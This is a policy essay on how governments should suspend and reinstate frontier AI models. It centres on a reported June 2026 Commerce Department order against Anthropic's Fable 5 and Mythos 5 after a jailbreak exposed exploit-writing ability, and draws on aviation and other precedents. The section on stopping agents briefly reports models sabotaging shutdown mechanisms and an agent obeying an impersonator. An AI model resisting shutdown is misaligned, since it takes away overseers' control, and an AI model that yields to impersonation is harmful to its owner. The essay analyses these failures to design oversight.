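A developer can't contest evidence it has never seen, and the evidence about a frontier model will often be classified. The D.C. Circuit ruled on this problem in 2014, after President Obama ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, but no right to see the classified evidence. A federal appeals court in California had gone further in 2012, in a case about a charity accused of supporting terrorism. It said the government should have considered providing an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

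Both would work for AI, and the judge could read the remaining evidence in private. More importantly, the developer often needs the technical details to fix the problem. Officials who find a jailbreak have good reason to hide it from the public, but almost none to hide it from the only company that can repair the model. They could still withhold how they learned that a foreign government was using the jailbreak.

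Secret standards are harder to justify than secret evidence. The Atlantic Council says the June suspension used "criteria the public has never seen." Developers whose staff have security clearances might be able to see the government's classified test of hacking abilities, but customers and competitors could not tell whether officials applied the test evenly.

### The risk of political misuse

An official can use safety as a pretext for punishing a company, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes this complaint about the June order, given the administration's earlier fight with Anthropic. Courts have disagreed about the government's motives. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public position on military uses of AI. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the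 company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts reviewed partly different actions, but the contrast shows how hard it is to prove a political motive. The Constitution also protects a single company from irrational discrimination, but Mark and Scher think courts are highly unlikely to overturn the loss of an AI license on this ground. They advise regulators to document each developer's violations, which would also help an honest regulator defend itself.

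A developer can sue over a suspension, but favoritism is even harder to challenge because courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If officials ignored a dangerous model because its developer had friends in government, probably nobody could force them to act. If the agency published its reasons for closing a serious case without a suspension, others could at least notice a pattern of favoritism.

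### Safeguards proposed for AI

Anthropic suggests several safeguards that policymakers could combine. One is to require the agency to sue for any remedy, so that a judge has to agree before a developer loses a model. This is the best protection against a political order, but it is slow. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for an emergency stay on 11 March 2026, and the court refused on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed to expedite the case but did not decide it until 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed it.

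For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic would therefore allow provisional orders that take effect before a ruling and end after a set period unless a court upholds them. A slow court would then disadvantage the government rather than the developer. But a dangerous model could return to the market because the judge ran out of time, so the judge should be able to grant a short extension after hearing both sides.

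Anthropic also proposes expedited review for developers but gives no deadline. The 200 days show why the law should include one. Another safeguard would bar the agency from favoring or penalizing a developer for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or its dangerous capabilities. This would be easier to enforce than the constitutional rule because the developer would not have to prove that the difference in treatment was irrational. But officials could still argue that two models were not equivalent.

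Anthropic's list does not include a congressional override, which would let Congress cancel a suspension. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot do this by a simple vote. It has to pass a bill, which a president who supported the suspension would probably veto. Congress could get around this by making every suspension expire after a fixed period unless it passed a law to extend it. But Congress is too slow and too partisan to judge whether a particular model is safe, so this would make more sense for a suspension lasting many months than for an emergency.

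### An illustrative timetable

The illustrative timetable below combines parts of these procedures and assumes a hosted model and an emergency order. No AI law or bill prescribes it.

| Time | Step | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours before the order, if the danger allows | The agency confidentially tells the developer the facts and hears its response | Administrative Procedure Act, EU law |
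| Day 0 | The order takes effect, with written reasons, its exact scope and the repairs that would end it | Nuclear power |
| Day 2 | Last day to challenge the immediate effect; the agency hands over its evidence, with summaries of anything classified | Aviation, the *Ralls* case and the charity case |
| Day 7 | An independent board decides whether adequate evidence supports the immediate effect | Aviation deadline, nuclear test |
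| Day 10 | Last day to appeal the order itself | Aviation |
| Day 40 | The board finishes a full hearing | Aviation |
| Day 45 | The order lapses unless a judge has upheld or briefly extended it | Anthropic's proposal, the FRONTIER Act's limit |
| Day 70 | The board issues its final decision, which either side can take to court | Aviation |

The agency could end the suspension at any point if the developer fixed the problem. As in aviation, the developer could waive the hearing deadline if it needed more time to test a repair, but the model would then stay offline longer.

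## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the controls as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

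Anthropic says the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards blocked the public from using it for this. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, in which vetted organizations look for flaws in their own systems before criminals find them.

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
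| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about a jailbreak of Fable |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has shut off both models worldwide |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
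| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organizations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

### How much warning Anthropic got

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable after its launch, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials too. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably wasn't simply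 trying to hurt the company.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next day. Officials told Politico that they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details beyond a "national security threat." They also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was available. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

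Amodei spoke to Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him this was a "bad decision." People close to Anthropic deny David Sacks's claim that the company refused to fix the jailbreak. Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept the model online, but it could hardly promise to fix a flaw within 90 minutes when the government had not described it in detail.

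Even on the officials' account, Anthropic had about a day's warning. That would have been enough in a real emergency if the company had known what it needed to answer.

### The letter and its scope

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The department did not release it, but reporters obtained copies. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered access by foreign nationals inside the United States, known as "deemed exports." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

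Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a license requirement addressed to one company. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters concern specific customers and often come before a public rule. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic.

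The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. Many customers had built Claude into their own software, where one automated connection might serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities. The only safe way to comply was to turn the models off for everyone. It is unclear whether officials intended this, but a few hours earlier they had asked Anthropic to take the models down entirely.

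Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was the export rule on military intelligence.

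The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests some legislators think it does not have that power yet. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

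The scope also matched the stated risk poorly. Axios reported that Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, so most people who lost the models were Americans and citizens of friendly countries. A determined Chinese agency might have got around those blocks, but better checks on suspicious accounts would have addressed that risk more directly.

### The evidence of a jailbreak

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. A White House official said the National Security Agency had also looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof." But Anthropic said that by the night of the shutdown the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had to rely on a report it believed was the basis for the order.

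Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's filters had blocked as a precaution, and had not unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. But Fox Business reported that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

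The available evidence favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who thought the government had overreacted, had read the research report, although Anthropic gave it to her. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not rule out that a skilled attacker could have used the same method to get something worse. Officials also did not have the results of these tests on 12 June.

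### Too many reasons

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not mention any facts that made this likely. Officials gave reporters several other reasons:

- Sacks pointed to the unrepaired jailbreak.
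- A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and a loss of trust.
- Other officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the president's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).
- A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos.
- An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos had to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the government's own security was strong enough.

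These reasons are compatible, but each would require a different remedy. A better filter would fix the jailbreak, and stricter vetting would deal with suspicious partners, but Anthropic could do nothing about the government's own security. Without a written list of conditions, Anthropic could not know which remedy would end the suspension.

The complaint about the executive order is the weakest. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case, but the order was only ten days old and the company did not yet have a finished procedure to follow.

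Kessler, the department's export-control chief, gave Congress another explanation in July. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the order. The department could clear this up by publishing its evaluation.

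### What Anthropic had told the government

Anthropic notified officials several times of Fable's planned launch on 9 June, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company. The government also took part in the weeks of testing before the launch, when testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model. But no law provided for such approval, so the company had no formal decision to rely on when officials changed their minds.

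An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. This is true, but Anthropic had not hidden the risk from the government. It had written in its launch announcement that it did not think any model could resist every jailbreak.

Officials had a stronger complaint about Mythos. A few weeks earlier, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier version. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more organizations already had access, but did not name them for several days. At that point the administration began to consider export controls, according to Gyu (2026), *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report.

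One of the organizations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denies any such link. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the access, while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without a threat. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

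The *Post* relied on anonymous officials, who had a reason to make the order look less hasty. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the export controls.

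Still, incomplete disclosure probably contributed to the order. The jailbreak affected Fable's safeguards, so it does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos, whereas worry about who was using Mythos does. But the late list cannot have been enough on its own, because officials knew about it and still did not object to the launch. The administration already distrusted Anthropic, and Amazon's report seems to have persuaded it to issue the order.

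The government also learned of the jailbreak from Amazon and other companies, not from Anthropic. The state reporting laws would not have helped, because a jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident.

Unfortunately, this may lead other developers' lawyers to advise them to volunteer less information to the government. No law required Anthropic to submit a list of partners, and it disclosed the additional organizations itself. A company that never gave the government a list could not have been caught exceeding it. Officials could reply that they objected to the delay in naming the organizations, not to the disclosure, but the lawyers might still give the same advice.

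### The terms of the return

Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Government officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Ten days later, Lutnick accepted much less when he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

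More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check users' nationality. For this short list of known organizations, the exemption solved the practical problem that had shut down the models two weeks earlier. The letter did not address Fable, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners when the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick based that decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

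Anthropic has publicly described one technical change. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the older Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

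The company also made four commitments about its future work with the government:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
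- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

The first commitment is close to the voluntary program in the executive order. Only the second deals directly with what went wrong in June, and it would give the government a reason to expect such news from Anthropic first. Anthropic says the commitments build on nearly two years of cooperation, but it announced them on the day it got its models back, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

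The public also has only Anthropic's version of the deal. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither side has described a penalty for breaking the commitments, though Kessler came close in July when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary path.

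### Review by Congress and the courts

Nobody outside the executive branch reviewed the order before it ended, and Anthropic had no independent board to appeal to. Under the deadlines for emergency aviation orders, such a board would have had to rule on the immediate shutdown by about 19 June.

Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued instead. The company, which had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Public reports mention no ruling. The controls were withdrawn a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. If so, the department's new claim of power over hosted models remains untested.

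Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what facts supported the claim about military intelligence, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. It also asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for identifying emerging technologies. The members wanted answers by 26 June, and Kessler's testimony three weeks later covered only part of what they had asked.

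At that hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary control under the same export rules. The control would be based on technical criteria, apply to every developer, and show them what the government considers dangerous.

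### Was the suspension justified?

The best argument for the government's action is that it was fast. Both models were offline about a day after Jassy's call, whereas a lawsuit could have taken months. The danger was also plausible. Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a major technology company had just told officials that those safeguards could fail. Officials could not know that evening how far the jailbreak went, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable, even if the answer turned out to be reassuring.

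The defense weakens with each day after that. Anthropic's experts were in Washington by 14 June, and the comparison with other models did not require weeks. A narrower order was probably possible too. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic might have been able to do the same with most security work while it trained the new classifier. Lawyers, students and programmers could then have kept using Fable for everything else.

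The shutdown also harmed security. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their systems lost it for at least two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer, although the order was supposed to protect those systems from hackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Many critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks and a White House official deny any connection. The administration approved the list of 111 Mythos partners after that dispute, which is some evidence that it was not simply looking for an excuse. But officials' own comments make the denial less convincing. One told Axios, "They screwed us," and a source familiar with the administration's thinking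 suggested that the solution might be a change in Anthropic's attitude. A company's attitude is a bad reason to keep a model offline, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell how much it affected the decision.

The 18-day suspension was short compared with others. Cruise, for example, went more than a year without regaining its driverless permits. However, Lutnick's letter had no end date, the suspension ended through private bargaining, and Anthropic got no assurance that it would not happen again. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage the company's reputation whatever the outcome (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

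## Carrying out a suspension and deciding when to end it

Lutnick's June letter specified who could no longer use Fable and Mythos, but not what evidence would end the restriction or who would judge that evidence. Most AI laws omit this too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards, company policies and similar documents and found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. None of the forty specifies who may authorize a system's return to service, or on what evidence.

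### What an order should cover

An order should identify a model by its weights as well as its product name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with two names, and a developer could sell the same weights under a third. The order should also cover derivatives, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions. California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a workable scope. According to Perez, its "full shutdown" included the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Other companies' derivatives would need separate orders.

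The order should then list the users and functions to cut off, which works only if the developer can separate them. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use. It would also require officials to consider ordering milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had proposed a range of such measures and advised planning for recovery afterward.

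AI agents are harder to stop than chatbots. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's instructions, often on another company's servers. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to outside tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops only the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received, such as making a payment. A suspension order should therefore also require the companies running agents to cancel pending actions.

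A careless stop can also cause harm. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and left its locomotive switched off, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes depended on the locomotive for pressure. They lost it, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's records could leave them in a dangerous state.

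The developer also can't count on the agent to obey. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. Another agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, shutting itself down and deleting its files. The developer should use controls that the agent can't alter, and check that a stop command is genuine.

The order also needs to go to cloud companies that resell the model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud kept later shutdown dates for both, according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). A gap like this is harmless in an ordinary retirement, but in a suspension it would leave the model on sale.

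A total ban on internal use would usually go too far, because the developer has to run the model to repair it. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is a better example to follow. The company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Perez says OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued.

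Finally, someone has to check that the developer has obeyed the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Department of Homeland Security would then verify this through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. Penalties for violating an order could reach $20 million a day. An official can check a public chatbot by trying to use it, but checking internal use requires access to the company's servers or logs. Deletion is even harder to verify. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, it relied on the company's sworn statement.

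### How much notice customers need

Businesses that have built a model into their software lose part of their product when the model goes offline. The best evidence on how they cope comes from ordinary retirements, which developers announce in advance. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date, and half of all changes came more than 39 days after it.

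Longer notice seems to help a lot. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 percent of the changes were late, compared with 13 percent for an OpenAI service that customers had a year to leave. The comparison isn't quite fair, because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged people to plan. The 82 percent figure also overstates the damage, because only 40 percent of the late changes were repairs to a working product and some of the software was not in active use. A hospital with a support contract may do better than the average project on GitHub.

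Still, if most customers miss a deadline two months away, nearly all of them will be unprepared for an emergency order. Some won't notice that the model has been withdrawn. One app for identifying dog breeds labelled every dog a golden retriever after its model was retired.

A wind-down period long enough for ordinary customers would be too long in an emergency. It would be better for the developer to redirect those customers automatically to an older model without the fault, and for critical users such as hospitals and power companies to test a backup in advance. The authority could also let a short list of critical users keep the suspended model for a few days. This makes sense if the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, because a known hospital is unlikely to do so, but much less sense if the model itself is acting dangerously.

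Individuals can depend on a model too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies the Keep4o movement, which campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, and argues that replacing a model can disrupt what people have built up through long use. That disruption is a weak reason to leave a dangerous model online, but it does justify telling users what is happening and how long it may last.

### What an order can do about released weights

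Once somebody downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor, limit, update or switch off that copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

An authority can still make the remaining copies harder to find and use. It can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says such removals significantly hinder many casual malicious users, but not determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. The authority could also forbid cloud companies from running the model and businesses from selling products based on it. The cloud ban would probably matter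 most for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own. Perez found no law in force that gives an authority emergency power over these companies, and recommends creating one.

These measures work best in the first hours after a release. They also have no force abroad, and Chinese developers now supply many of the leading open models. A developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it. Ending a suspension is therefore meaningful mainly for hosted models.

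### The 737 MAX: grounded for 20 months

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China did, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened in between. Boeing redesigned the flight software to use both of the plane's flight control computers at once. The FAA tested how the new software handled failures, audited its development twice and flew the plane. Crews from four airlines took part in further tests.

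Other people checked the FAA's work. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped test the new training on pilots with varied experience. A board with members from NASA, the Air Force and elsewhere reviewed Boeing's repairs, and none of its members had worked on the original certification. The public could comment on both the repairs and the training.

The order ended at different times for different planes. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), existing American planes needed the repairs before they could fly again, and airlines had to train their pilots. The FAA inspected each newly built MAX itself before certifying it. The FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some planes again, on alternating weeks, from late September 2025. The FAA (2026) extended this to all new MAX planes in July 2026, after eight months of data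 on production quality.

The magazine Flying reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticized the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing. The use of outside reviewers partly answers this criticism. A more serious limitation is that the review focused on the causes of the two crashes, not on how well Boeing built its planes. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar planes until mechanics had inspected them. A regulator can confirm that a company has fixed one fault and still know little about what might fail next.

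### ChatGPT in Italy: back within a month

On 20 March 2023, a ChatGPT data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. In April it gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce a proper age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

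Officials could check the notice and the age question by opening the website, but they could not so easily check whether OpenAI had left a person's data out of training.

The later fine had much less effect. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not being open with users about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations.

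The block produced changes in four weeks, while almost three years of investigation and litigation ended with no fine. The annulment shows that a regulator should settle early which authority is responsible for a company, especially in the EU, where several may have a claim. It doesn't show that OpenAI had complied with the law.

### Grok: back on promises

In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to the Lowy Institute.

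Reports disagree about when the blocks on Grok ended. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) said on 26 January that all three countries had restored access. But an Indonesian official did not announce the return until 1 February, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally* gives 23 January for Malaysia and the Philippines. That date is fairly reliable for Malaysia but less so for the Philippines, because Marketing-Interactive reported after Indonesia's decision that the Philippines was still only considering restoring access.

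Indonesia let Grok return after the social network X, which hosts it, promised in writing to take concrete steps. Business Today (2026) reports that the Indonesian ministry planned to test X's claims and would suspend access again if it found violations. Malaysia said it had confirmed the new safeguards before lifting its block, but news reports do not describe how it confirmed them.

Checking afterward is risky when the victims include children. Officials could have tried the banned requests themselves within a day, although they would have needed a lawful way to do it, such as using photographs of consenting adults.

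| Stop | Length | What changed before the return | What the regulator could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX in the United States | 20 months | Flight software, pilot training, maintenance | Nearly all of it, through tests, audits and flights |
| ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object, an age question | The visible changes, but hardly the use of data in training |
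| Grok in Indonesia | 22 days | X made written commitments | Little before the return; the ministry planned tests afterward |
| Grok in Malaysia | About 12 days | X added safeguards | Officials said they had confirmed the safeguards |
| Grok in the Philippines | About 8 days, if the reported date is right | xAI promised corrections | Reports describe monitoring after the return |

The shorter stops were short partly because they involved less checking, and partly because changing a website takes less time than redesigning and repairing aircraft. A frontier model that could help cause a catastrophe should get checks as independent as those on the MAX. Most of these checks could take only days or weeks, because testers can run thousands of trials at once.

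### What the developer should have to prove

The authority should have to justify a suspension. To end it, the developer should have to show that it has removed the fault named in the order, because the developer has the model and the logs. It should not have to prove that the model is safe in every respect, which nobody can do. If officials find a different danger, they should issue a new order with its own evidence. Otherwise they could keep adding conditions to the first order indefinitely. Officials don't need to wait for every investigation to end before they lift a suspension. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service while Ethiopia was still investigating the crash there.

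Somebody other than the developer should test the repair, and the authority should set the passing score in advance. Suppose a new filter stops 99 percent of jailbreak attempts. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The passing score should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the account.

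The required failure rate also determines how large the test must be. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail. Testers should try variations as well as the technique in the original report, because attackers change their methods when one fails. A filter that recognizes only the reported technique would pass a test that used only that technique, but it would give little protection against these attackers.

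A staged return gives the authority a chance to notice problems before everyone has access. Mythos went back to selected organizations first, and Cruise started again with human drivers. The authority should decide beforehand which results would justify moving to the next stage and which would reverse the last one. A small trial can easily miss rare dangers. If one conversation in a million leads to serious misuse, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. The developer would therefore have to keep monitoring for the fault, and reporting what it finds, long after the full return.

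### Deadlines and revocation

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider an order, and the government would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would fail. The bill sets no time limit on the order itself and no conditions for ending it, as Perez points out, so an overworked agency could keep a model offline by doing nothing. Letting the model return automatically after a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on the market. A better rule would give the agency perhaps ten working days to test a repair and, if it missed that deadline, let an independent board decide.

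A long suspension becomes a revocation in practice, because a frontier model would be badly out of date after 20 months, whereas an airliner grounded for that long is still worth flying. After about six months, the authority should have to let the model return with limits, start revocation proceedings with a full hearing, or convince the board that a repair is close. Revocation would be reasonable if the developer had failed to fix the fault after a fair chance, refused independent tests or lied about the repair. An honest developer with a difficult engineering problem should normally get more time.

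### Repaired models and their successors

A repaired model needs a new deployment decision, limited to the repair and anything else the repair may have changed. Kim cites research showing that average scores can hide failures on individual tasks, so a repaired model may look better overall and still have lost an ability or a safeguard. Testers should repeat the old safety tests as well as the new one.

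Whether a suspension covers a successor should depend on what the successor shares with the suspended model. If the developer built it from the same weights, or protects it with the safeguard that failed, the order should cover it until tests show that the fault is gone. Otherwise the developer could escape a suspension by changing the model's name. A model trained separately and without that safeguard shouldn't need permission under the order, because that would turn a suspension of one model into a ban on the company. But the developer should have to run the same tests on it before release and send the authority the results.

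Developers constantly adjust their models and filters, and a small agency couldn't approve every change. The terms for resuming deployment could list the few changes that need a new decision from the agency, such as new weights, a weaker safeguard or access to more powerful tools. After any other change, the developer would repeat the agreed tests and keep the results for inspection.
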